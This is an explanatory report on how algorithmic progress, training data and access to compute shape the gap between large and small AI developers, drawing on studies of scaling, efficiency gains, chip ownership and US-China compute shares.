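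Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago sorted several well-known methods into compute-dependent advances, which give their main benefit in large runs, and compute-independent ones, which help at every size. To test them, they then trained reduced versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters and compared how many training steps each version took to reach the same loss.

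| Method | What it does | Expected type | Gain, 50 million | Gain, 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Keeps values inside the network in a steady range | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Encode the order of tokens | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up the same calculation on a chip | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
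| Multi-query attention | Shares stored data between parts of the model | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Lets each token draw on only some earlier ones | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues consider their classification confirmed because the two compute-dependent methods harmed the smaller model and only slightly harmed the larger one. This is weak support, since one model is only about twice the size of the other and neither method produced a gain at either size. The supposedly compute-independent methods lost about half their combined gain in the larger model, so by the definition of f(C) they also depend on scale, in the opposite direction.

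Two of the results also don't fit the paper's definition of gain. In the larger model, multi-query attention and sparse attention both reached a lower loss than the baseline in the same number of steps. That should give each a gain above 1, but the paper reports less than 1 for both.

Multi-query attention is a poor test case because it is meant to make a finished model more efficient to run. It reduces the data that the model must keep in memory and reread for every token it generates. In the original 2019 experiments, training took about as long as before, but generating a token took 3.8 microseconds instead of 46. Comparing training losses can't reveal this benefit, though an engineer can calculate the memory saving from the design without training a model. Sanderson and colleagues reply that they were classifying only the method's effect on training. If so, their result is weak evidence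 about whether a small developer would have recognised the method's value.

### Better data as a rival explanation

Ho doubts scale dependence explains everything. His best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, efficiency would have improved a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet he doesn't find the two designs that different. He thinks better training data explains much of the rest.

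Ho draws on *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025). Millidge points out that the Chinese model Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2, despite having nearly the same architecture and training setup. He attributes the improvement to more data and, above all, to data that closely matches the tasks used to test models. He writes from experience in the field and admits that he offers no detailed evidence.

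Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models using different combinations of the public training recipes and public text collections of successive years from 2019 to 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. In runs of 10^19 FLOP, the newest data was worth a factor of 12.0 over the oldest, and the newest recipe a factor of 3.7.

Patel and Han's result and the MIT results could both be right, because the two experiments measured different things. Patel and Han's oldest recipe is GPT-2, which is already a Transformer, so the most important scale-dependent change happened before their starting point. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, so their experiments couldn't measure gains from better data. Patel and Han also warn that their runs were too small to show gains that appear only at scale. Both results would hold if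 a change of architecture around 2017 grew more valuable with every larger run, and most of the new improvement in the following years came from data.

If progress comes mostly from scale-dependent methods, developers with little compute gain less than large ones from the same published paper, but if it comes mostly from data, they may gain at least as much from a public collection of well-filtered text. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for large models because they have the capacity to learn from almost anything. But much of the best data isn't public. Ho notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including simulated environments in which models practise tasks. Generating synthetic data also takes compute. Large developers would therefore still gain more even if progress came mostly from data, mainly because they have more money.

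Ho observes that models improved a lot in the year before he wrote, while training compute grew little. This favours the data explanation for recent progress, because a method whose gain depends on larger runs can't easily account for it. He still concludes that both causes matter, and he isn't sure that either explanation fits the numbers.

### Whether small tests can reveal a large gain

Scale dependence may also help the owner of large hardware recognise good ideas. Josephson (2025), who co-wrote the Chicago paper, argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the advances with the largest gains can look useless or harmful in small runs, so only organisations with a lot of compute can find out which ones are worth having.

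The invented method from the first table shows how this could happen and how to avoid it. At 10^18 FLOP it does no better than the old method with a third of the compute, and a group that ran only this test would drop it. A group that also tested it at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP would see the gain rise from 0.32 to 0.56 to 1. A gain of 1 only matches the old method, but the trend suggests a large gain at 10^24 FLOP. A run of 10^20 FLOP costs about $225 at $2 per chip-hour, so a developer can find such a trend without large hardware. The method's value at scale then depends on whether the trend continues.

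The history of the Transformer supports this more optimistic view. It was already far ahead of its competitors in the original tests, which by Barnett's count took very little compute. The MIT group's final experiments, which detected the difference in slope, took three days on eight V100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2017, though the group knew what to look for. Josephson reports a similar objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress in algorithms hasn't slowed even though few developers can make the largest runs. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of its compute. Josephson answers that "small" experiments at leading labs now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is more than most outsiders have.

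Extrapolation can fail, however, even for a well-funded lab. Later researchers traced OpenAI's bad advice of 2020 partly to the small size of the models in its experiments. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives two reasons why the correction took until 2022: the mistake did little harm until training runs became very large, and finding it required many expensive runs. For both reasons, labs already working at that size have an advantage. Ho also quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

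Small tests are least useful for methods that don't work at all below a certain size, because they show no trend to extrapolate. Reinforcement learning for reasoning is probably one of these methods, because the model learns from its successful attempts and a weak model has almost none. If a weak model solves one problem in a million and a stronger one solves one in ten, a thousand attempts will probably give the first no successes and the second about a hundred. Ho thinks this kind of training would have been wasted on a model like GPT-2. Forethought thinks the gains from reinforcement learning probably grow with scale, but says nobody has measured how they vary with compute. If Forethought is right, a developer without a large model had little chance of properly testing the most important advance of recent years. That has since changed, because small developers can now start from strong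 open models.

There is a further reason to be careful about reading the record as a law of nature. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that past progress was biased towards large runs, and describe an extreme version of it:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A equals T. From then on, a developer with 100 times the compute of another has 10,000 times the capability, and no new idea will help the poorer one. (The paper uses the formula to ask how far AI could speed up its own development on fixed hardware.) But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. Developers who expected their compute to stay small would have had reason to look for other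 methods, and might have found some.

Even when only a large run can show how much a method helps, other developers may soon find out too. Forethought points out that a growing gain also becomes easier to notice. If the Transformer were still undiscovered today, a clumsy first version might beat the LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, and a developer at that scale wouldn't need good judgement to see the gain. The first developer to reach a given size sees the gain first, but the next one to get there will also find the method easier to spot than it would have been in a smaller run, even without learning anything from the first.

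## Whether a shared method narrows the gap between developers

Suppose that a new method gives the same gain at every scale, and that every developer learns of it on the same day and can use it equally well. Whether the method brings poorer developers closer to richer ones depends on how one measures the gap.

### Two effects of the same gain

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a simple model of this situation. It describes how much performance a developer gets for its money, which they call compute investment efficiency:

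performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the amount a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts that money into operations at current chip prices, and f_a converts the operations into performance using current methods. Performance means something directly measurable, such as a model's error in predicting text. Pilz and his co-authors distinguish it from capabilities, the things a model can do in the real world, which may appear suddenly once performance is high enough.

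Cheaper chips or better methods lower the cost of a given level of performance, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). They also let each developer get more performance from the same budget (the performance effect). The access effect is easy to see in past prices. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is easier to overlook because it consists of better models that nobody could have built before.

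If one developer has 100 units of compute and another has 10, only the first can reach a capability that needs 50. If a new method then makes training ten times as efficient, the capability needs only 5 units and both developers can reach it. But the larger developer can now do with its 100 units what would have taken 1,000 before.

| | Larger developer | Smaller developer |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 100 | 10 |
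| Worth under the old method, after one tenfold gain | 1,000 | 100 |
| Worth under the old method, after a second tenfold gain | 10,000 | 1,000 |

If another capability would have needed 500 under the old method, the larger developer reaches it after the first gain and the smaller one only after the second. Pilz and his co-authors conclude that large investors will usually discover new capabilities first, while older capabilities spread to smaller companies and eventually to individuals. The larger budget is still ten times the smaller one. Epoch AI makes the same point about tricks that help both sides equally.

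The smaller developer's wait does change, because it depends on how fast efficiency improves:

wait in years = ln(ratio of budgets) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency gain)

Ho's best guess is that better methods and data improve efficiency tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget is one year behind. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, the developer is about 20 months behind. Faster progress therefore shortens the delay, but the leader also gets further ahead during each month of delay.

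Heim and Huang applied this reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 in January 2025, when news coverage treated the model's low training cost as a sign that large clusters mattered less. DeepSeek had trained the model on about 2,000 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Heim and Huang argued that the same efficiency gains would probably let other companies build stronger models on larger clusters. They also suspected that DeepSeek had needed a lot of hardware to discover those gains, since it reportedly had 50,000 H800s.

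### Evidence from 809 models

Both effects appear in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which analyzes 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. The paper estimates how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, came from training compute, progress shared across the field, the developer's own techniques and factors specific to that model.

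Compute accounted for 77% of the best model's performance at the start of the period and 88% at the end. Over the same period, the compute needed for a modest score of 15% (after correcting for guessing) fell 50-fold among major developers and about 8,000-fold when small developers are included.

Both results are less precise than they look. For GPT-4.5, the last of the best models, Mertens and his colleagues had to rely on an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for training, which seems far too high. At the top of Epoch AI's range, 100,000 H100s running for 165 days at 35% of their 16-bit speed would perform only about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. When the team dropped all estimates from the source of the GPT-4.5 figure, compute still explained most of the improvement in the best models. The 50-fold fall probably overstates the access effect, because it ends with Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by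 cutting down a larger model, and the count leaves out the compute that went into that larger model.

### What the simple model leaves out

Pilz and his co-authors first assume that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets each improvement, and that developers can only use models they trained themselves. They then relax these assumptions.

Large investors have raised their spending much faster than others. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in compute in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. If the larger developer in the example triples its budget while the smaller one keeps its budget the same, the gap between them grows from tenfold to thirtyfold, whatever methods they share.

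Leaders may also keep improvements to themselves. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but revealed almost none of this for GPT-4. A company that designs its own chips, as Google does, can also get compute more cheaply than the customers who rent from it.

Mertens and colleagues found that such private advantages are real but don't clearly belong to the developers with the most compute. All ten major developers in their data used compute more efficiently than small developers, by factors ranging from 2.3 for DeepSeek to about 60 for Microsoft. Companies that trained larger models appeared much less efficient, but the estimate is imprecise and not statistically significant. Efficiency also varied widely within companies, so a developer can evidently know good methods and still produce an inefficient model. After adjusting for release date and developer, the team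 found that a model near the top of the efficiency range used compute 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom.

Other assumptions help smaller developers. A leader may release a model's parameters, which lets others use it without paying for its training. A task may also have a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so nobody gains much by spending more on the problem. If going above 500 added nothing useful in the example, the larger developer would reach the ceiling with the first tenfold gain and the smaller one would reach it with the second.

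Developers with equally capable models may still not have equal commercial success. In a winner-take-all market, an early leader can keep its customers after losing its technical lead. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Google building its chatbot into its search engine and office software, which makes it harder for users to switch to a rival. Early profits can also pay for operating at a larger scale, which lowers costs. Even at the performance ceiling, a developer with more chips can run more copies of its model.

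Competition can also make a tiny technical lead valuable. In automated trading, a slightly faster program can take nearly all the profit from a price difference, and in a lawsuit the side with the better argument wins even if the other side's is almost as good.

### The case that small budgets catch up

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Hans Gundlach also led the MIT study of scale-dependent methods. *Meek Models* accepts that the leaders will keep spending more, but argues that each increase will improve their models so little that a developer with a small, fixed budget will end up with a model nearly as good.

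They start from a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla formula:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is effective compute, meaning operations adjusted for better algorithms, and the removable loss is the part above 1.7. The small developer spends $1,000 on every model, which initially buys 10^20 FLOP. Each year hardware delivers 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year. The frontier developer gets the same improvements and also raises its spending 3.57-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. If both start with $1,000, the gap in loss after t years is

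gap = 1070 × [(3.92^t × 10^20)^(−0.155) − (14^t × 10^20)^(−0.155)]

The table gives the results.

| Year | Frontier budget | Removable loss, small developer | Removable loss, frontier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 |
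| 15 | $200 billion | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The gap rises, peaks and then shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives the time of the peak:

t = ln[ln(14) ÷ ln(3.92)] ÷ (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years

This formula uses the time since the starting budget was enough to train a leading model, rather than the budget itself. GPT-2 cost an estimated $25,000 to $50,000 to train in 2019, and for a budget of that size the gap would peak in the early to mid-2020s. The scaling exponent matters more, and with the lower exponent that OpenAI estimated in 2020, the gap keeps growing for about a decade.

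No company can raise its spending 3.57-fold every year for long, as the $200 billion in the last row shows. But slower growth would only help the small developer. When Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the frontier stopped growing after five years, the gap in loss changed little.

They show how small the remaining gap is by calculating how much human text an ideal judge would need to tell, with 95% confidence, which model predicts it better. Their formula gives about 13 tokens at the peak and about 80 in year 15, a sixfold increase but still only a short paragraph.

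The small developer also falls further behind in time, needing 9.7 years to match the frontier's year-5 model and 19.3 years to match its year-10 model. The gap in loss still shrinks because the frontier's later gains are so small.

People who only want to use a model catch up much faster. Gundlach and his co-authors assume that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year, so a fixed budget per token buys a model that is effectively nine times larger each year. Training a model ten times larger takes about a hundred times the compute, so these users can soon afford to run the best model available. They still need someone to train that model and let others use it.

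The evidence so far fits the claim about users better than the claim about developers. On MMLU-Pro, models priced at 50 cents to $1 per million tokens quickly approached the performance of the best models at any price. To test the claim about developers, Gundlach and his co-authors had only the sizes of open models as a rough guide to training budgets. The gap by that measure appeared steady or growing, but they call the data inconclusive.

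They also limit their argument to models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. A model trained by reinforcement learning or on data it generates itself can learn skills that the text doesn't contain, and they don't know whether the gap would close for such models. Even on ordinary text, a tiny difference in average loss can hide a large difference in ability. For instance, a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict the few tokens that depend on them.

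### Bounded and unbounded measures

The table above can also support the conclusion that the developers are moving apart. Although the difference between their removable losses shrinks, the ratio grows. The small developer's removable loss is 1.8 times the frontier's in year 3, 7 times in year 10, and 19 times in year 15.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, worked out which measures behave in which way. All three *Meek Models* authors took part. Let P(C) be the score of a model with effective compute C, and let one developer's compute grow by a factor of a each year while another's grows by a larger factor, b. The gap closes if

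P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t grows

for every starting point C₀ and every b > a > 1. The group calls measures that meet this condition "meek" and the others "mighty".

If more compute never lowers the score, the gap between two developers eventually narrows on any measure with an upper limit. Both scores rise towards the same limit, and the leader's gains shrink as it gets close. Mertens and his colleagues estimate that, on a test scored from 0 to 100%, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. This raises a score of 50% to 69%, but a score of 90% to only 95%.

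On an unbounded measure, the gap between two developers closes only if the score grows more slowly than log(log C). If their compute C grows exponentially at different rates, log C rises linearly for each, and the ratio between their values settles at a constant. Taking the logarithm again turns that constant ratio into a constant gap. Log(log C) rises only from 3.8 to 4.5 (in natural logarithms) as compute goes from 10^20 to 10^40 FLOP. Few measures grow more slowly than that, so the gap persists or grows on nearly all unbounded measures in use.

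The same models can converge on one measure and diverge on another. METR, an organisation that tests AI on long tasks, reports a "time horizon": the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. This has no upper limit. The success rate on tasks of one fixed length can't exceed 100%. Fogelson and colleagues took a METR trend in which the frontier's time horizon doubles every seven months, and assumed that a developer with a fixed budget has followed the same path at 55% of the speed since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Their formulas give these figures:

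| Years after GPT-4 | Time horizon, frontier | Time horizon, fixed budget | One-hour tasks, frontier | One-hour tasks, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 51% | 29% |
| 4 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% |
| 8 | 1,300 hours | 18 hours | 99.8% | 92% |
| 12 | 150,000 hours | 250 hours | over 99.9% | 99% |

The group offers this as an illustration, not a forecast. The last row would mean a task of about 75 working years. Someone who needs one-hour jobs done would eventually have little reason to pay for the leading model, but someone who wants to hand over the longest possible project would always have a reason to pay for it.

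Two models can be almost equally accurate on single steps but differ greatly in how long a task they can complete. Suppose a task consists of many independent steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that fails one step in 1,000 has an even chance of completing 693 steps. A model that makes a nineteenth as many mistakes has an even chance of completing about 13,000, though both are right at least 99.9% of the time on any single step. Real agents can often notice and repair their mistakes, so the numbers will differ in practice.

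Pilz and Gundlach disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Pilz and his co-authors compare the value of different budgets and ask who reaches the next capability first, and neither comparison has a built-in limit. Gundlach and his co-authors measure loss, which can't fall below a fixed floor. Each side also accepts part of the other's case. Pilz and his co-authors recognise that smaller developers can catch up when performance has a ceiling, and Gundlach and his co-authors recognise that developers may not converge in competitive games.

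Neither kind of measure applies to a contest where only rank matters, such as a government contract awarded to the developer of the highest-scoring model. The leader can win every time even as its margin shrinks towards zero.

Convergence on bounded measures can also take a very long time. It requires small developers to keep receiving some shared improvements. If leaders publish less, convergence slows down, and if all sharing stops and chips stop getting cheaper, it ends. Methods whose gains rise with scale also delay it, because they make the leader's effective compute grow faster. Fogelson and his colleagues calculate where the gap ends up, but a company or government may care more about the years before that.

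### Dangerous capabilities

For some dangers, most of the harm becomes possible once a model can reliably do a particular task, such as guiding a novice through the hard steps of making a biological weapon. A better model adds little to the harm, so the measure is in effect bounded. The danger then depends mainly on how many people have access to a model above the threshold, and every gain in efficiency increases that number.

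A recent case in software security shows that a model can be capable of harm without being the best. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, a model from China's Z.ai that anyone can download, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. Epoch AI rates GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

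Other aspects of an attack have no obvious limit, including how many targets an attacker can handle at once and how quickly it adapts to a defender who is also using AI. Being ahead does matter for these, as does having enough chips to run many copies of a model. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, hope that leading developers can use the "critical period" between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its spread. These developers could, for example, use their stronger models to find and repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

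The Firefox case shows that this may not be enough. Somebody had already found and fixed the flaws, but users were still exposed because they hadn't received the updates. A better model for finding flaws wouldn't have protected them. Biology may be harder still, since even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

Smaller developers may be the first to reach some dangerous capabilities. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train. That much compute would now cost about $225, so the cost would do little to stop others from training a similar model, though they would still need the data and expertise.

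The effect of restricting a rival's access to chips therefore depends on the danger. It can keep the rival behind on an unbounded measure for as long as the restriction lasts, but it only delays when the rival reaches a threshold. Cutting the rival's compute to a tenth delays it by between one year and 20 months, the same wait as for the smaller developer in the example. If somebody releases a model that is already above the threshold, the rival can download it and skip the wait.

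## Who controls the largest hardware, and whether they lead

How long a developer has to wait to match a rival's capabilities depends on how much compute each of them has. A company's compute is hard to establish, because it can rent out chips that it owns, or do all its work on chips that it doesn't own. It can also have many chips and be unable to use most of them for one project. The ranking of companies therefore depends on whether we count the chips they own, the chips they use, or the chips they can use for a single project.

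### Owners and users

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owned the most, about a quarter, thanks to the TPU chips it designs itself. xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, was the only large independent developer that owned most of the compute it used.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much compute each developer used at the end of 2025, regardless of who owned it. The table compares compute used with compute owned, in H100-equivalents.

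| Company | Owned | Used for its own leading AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | somewhat under half of what was running |
| Meta | 2.3 million | perhaps half |
| OpenAI | almost none | 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | almost none | 1 million or more |
| xAI | most of what it used | 600,000 to 700,000 |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | about 7 million together | unknown |

The 7 million in the last row is the five companies' 71% minus Google's and Meta's shares. Much of it serves cloud customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon also train their own large models, but Epoch AI doesn't know how much compute they use for this and considers their efforts less mature than Google's or Meta's.

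Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips by taking the sales that chip makers report and dividing them among buyers using company disclosures, press reports and analysts' estimates. According to its *AI Chip Owners*, the published figures are medians from simulations that vary both the number of chips and each buyer's share. The figures count chips when the maker books the sale, which can be months before anyone switches them on. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if the delay was three months, and 12 million if it was six.

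Assuming this delay is three months, Google had about 4 million running. Roughly half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, and recommendation systems and other products take part of the rest. Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, probably had a little less than 2 million, including the chips that serve those models to users. OpenAI had 1.7 million, and Epoch AI can't tell which of the two labs had more.

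The estimate for OpenAI is the most reliable of those for developers that rent their compute. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using the power needs of Nvidia's hardware. A second calculation, based on the $16 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025, gave a similar result. If the 1.9 gigawatts included cooling and other building power, the estimate would be up to 30% too high. It also leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers, which might add 25%.

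The evidence on Anthropic's computing capacity conflicts. An internal OpenAI memo put it at 1.4 gigawatts, almost three quarters of OpenAI's, yet Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was only a little over 40% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year. Anthropic also uses many of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which are relatively cheap.

### How much the picture changed in 2026

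Estimates like these go out of date quickly. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a developer that only doubles its compute in a year loses more than a third of its share.

Anthropic expects to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2026 and to double that in 2027, according to a summary of its amended stock-market filing by the Chinese financial news site 金融界, *Anthropic招股文件显示，2026年底算力规模预计超3.5吉瓦，明年目标翻倍* (2026). Parekh gives 5 gigawatts for 2026, and forecasts that Epoch AI cited in May put both Anthropic and OpenAI at 5 to 6. Some of the difference may come from counting power for whole buildings instead of only the computing equipment. The company's own number is the better guide to its capacity.

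That number suggests slower growth than Anthropic's spending does. Going from 1.4 to 3.5 gigawatts is a 2.5-fold increase in power. When OpenAI tripled its power, its compute roughly quadrupled because newer chips are more efficient. With the same efficiency gain, Anthropic's compute would grow about 3.3-fold in 2026, to at least 3.3 million H100-equivalents, which would only keep pace with growth in the world's total compute.

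Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. But in the third quarter of 2026, about $5 billion of the $9.9 billion it spent on chips, power and data centres went on short-term contracts at higher prices. Ranking developers by spending would therefore exaggerate how much hardware Anthropic has gained.

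Compute will become more concentrated if OpenAI and Anthropic keep outgrowing everyone else. Epoch AI calculates that if the two companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, they will have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. They could not keep up that rate for much longer, because the extra chips would have to come from higher world production instead of from other users.

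### What a tenant can count on

A cloud company physically controls the chips it rents to a tenant. How far the tenant can rely on having use of them depends on the contract. Anthropic's contracts are better known than most because it had to describe them to investors.

Anthropic's agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft oblige it to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the compute, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (AIStockWire, 2026). Anthropic can end each agreement if the supplier commits a material breach and doesn't fix it. A supplier that took chips back halfway through a contract to train its own model would probably give Anthropic grounds to leave, and would lose a very large customer. But a supplier could keep the next generation of chips for its own researchers, or decline to renew, without breaching the contract.

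The agreements with SpaceX give Anthropic much less security. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that either side can end them on 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for the first and March for the second. At full delivery they cost about $3.1 billion a month, so three months would cost nearly as much as all of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter. SpaceX also owns xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and could have the chips back within three months if xAI found a method that needed an enormous training run.

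A tenant given ninety days' notice on the first day of a training run as long as GPT-4.5's could lose the cluster before finishing. Cape Fear Advisors also points out that the notice periods open before the long-term capacity meant to replace SpaceX's is due.

Forlini reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres. But it spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, about a twentieth of its compute bill for those months (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). The company rents its buildings, power and chips, and will depend on landlords for years, though on more of them than before.

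### Chips available for one run

Even a developer with secure access to its chips can't put all of them into a new method at once, because some are serving customers. Changing the software on those chips is easy, but the developer has to turn the customers away or move them elsewhere. These chips may also be in small groups at many sites, without the fast connections that a large training run needs. Developers have published little about how long such a switch takes.

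Serving customers takes less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending. If Anthropic stopped serving them, its research and training compute would increase by less than half, and it would have no revenue.

A developer can also get more compute by installing new chips. According to Epoch AI, the cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to install hardware in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. But the developer has to order the chips long before they are installed, or persuade another buyer to give theirs up.

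The location of a company's chips matters for large training runs. The largest run in Our World in Data's chart of notable models, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (released in September 2026), used an estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. It would have taken 26 days on all the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025, running at 25% of peak 16-bit speed. But OpenAI rented those chips mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so they were not all in one place.

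xAI had a third as much compute, but about 550,000 H100-equivalents of it were in two data centres in Memphis, Colossus 1 and 2. Together they could have finished the same run in 80 days. Anthropic had around 500,000 at a single Amazon campus in Indiana and would have needed 88. For a single run, then, the smaller developers may have been much closer to OpenAI than their totals suggest. That depends on how well OpenAI can spread one run over several sites.

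### Chinese developers

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, Dan Wang wrote in November 2026 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. The AI Futures Project had put the ratio at five to one for 2024. It estimated in *Why America Wins* that the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%. Estimates for individual Chinese companies are much rougher.

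If the United States and China still had 90% of the world's compute between them at the end of 2025, a seven-to-one US lead would give China about 11%, or 2.3 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed then. All Chinese companies together would have had about a third more than OpenAI. The AI Futures Project thought that DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's compute in 2024.

Export controls and lower spending both limit Chinese companies' compute. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimated that the controls also make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. China's own chips are improving, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia's, according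 to Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

Counts of Chinese-owned chips leave out some of the chips Chinese companies can use. Epoch AI's ownership data exclude smuggled chips and count rented chips under their owner rather than the company renting them. Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, rented these advanced chips in Norway through a Singaporean subsidiary. Each B200 is equivalent to a little over two H100s, so the rented chips amount to about 0.3% of the compute OpenAI used. It would take many such deals to change the overall comparison.

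A country could also make up for having less compute by concentrating it in one project. The AI Futures Project argues that the amount in a single project matters more than the national total. In its scenario, China puts two thirds of its compute into one national effort, giving that project 10% of the world's total. The leading American company has 15% to 20%, because the rest of America's compute is divided among its competitors. America has five times as much compute as China overall, but its leading project has only 1.5 to 2 times as much as China's. To do this, China would have to take chips away from its other companies, including some that now make good models.

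### Compute and skill in 809 models

The best statistical evidence on whether compute produces a lead comes from Mertens and colleagues, whose study of 809 models also supplied the estimates of how quickly modest capabilities become cheaper. They fitted this equation:

ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is a model's corrected MMLU-Pro score and C is its training compute. The period term represents progress shared by the field, and the developer term compares each company with small developers. Dividing either effect, or the remainder, by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result gives the equivalent multiple of compute. Shared progress between the first and last periods had an effect of 0.69, equivalent to 7.5 times as much compute.

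They then compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30% to 85%, an increase of 2.5 on the equation's logarithmic scale.

| Source of the improvement | Contribution |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by the field | +0.7 |
| Developer's own techniques | +0.3 |
| Peculiarities of the model | −1.3 |
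| Total (rounded) | +2.5 |

GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently than other OpenAI models, so the improvement was smaller than compute alone would have produced. Mertens and his colleagues conclude that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, and that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without more compute than its rivals.

Across all 809 models, however, compute explains only 32% of the differences in performance. Developers' techniques explain about 14%, and 47% remains unexplained. Compute dominates at the frontier because the two models compared there differ about 5,000-fold in compute, which outweighs differences in skill. Two rivals releasing models in the same month might differ only two- or threefold in compute, so skill could easily decide which of them is ahead.

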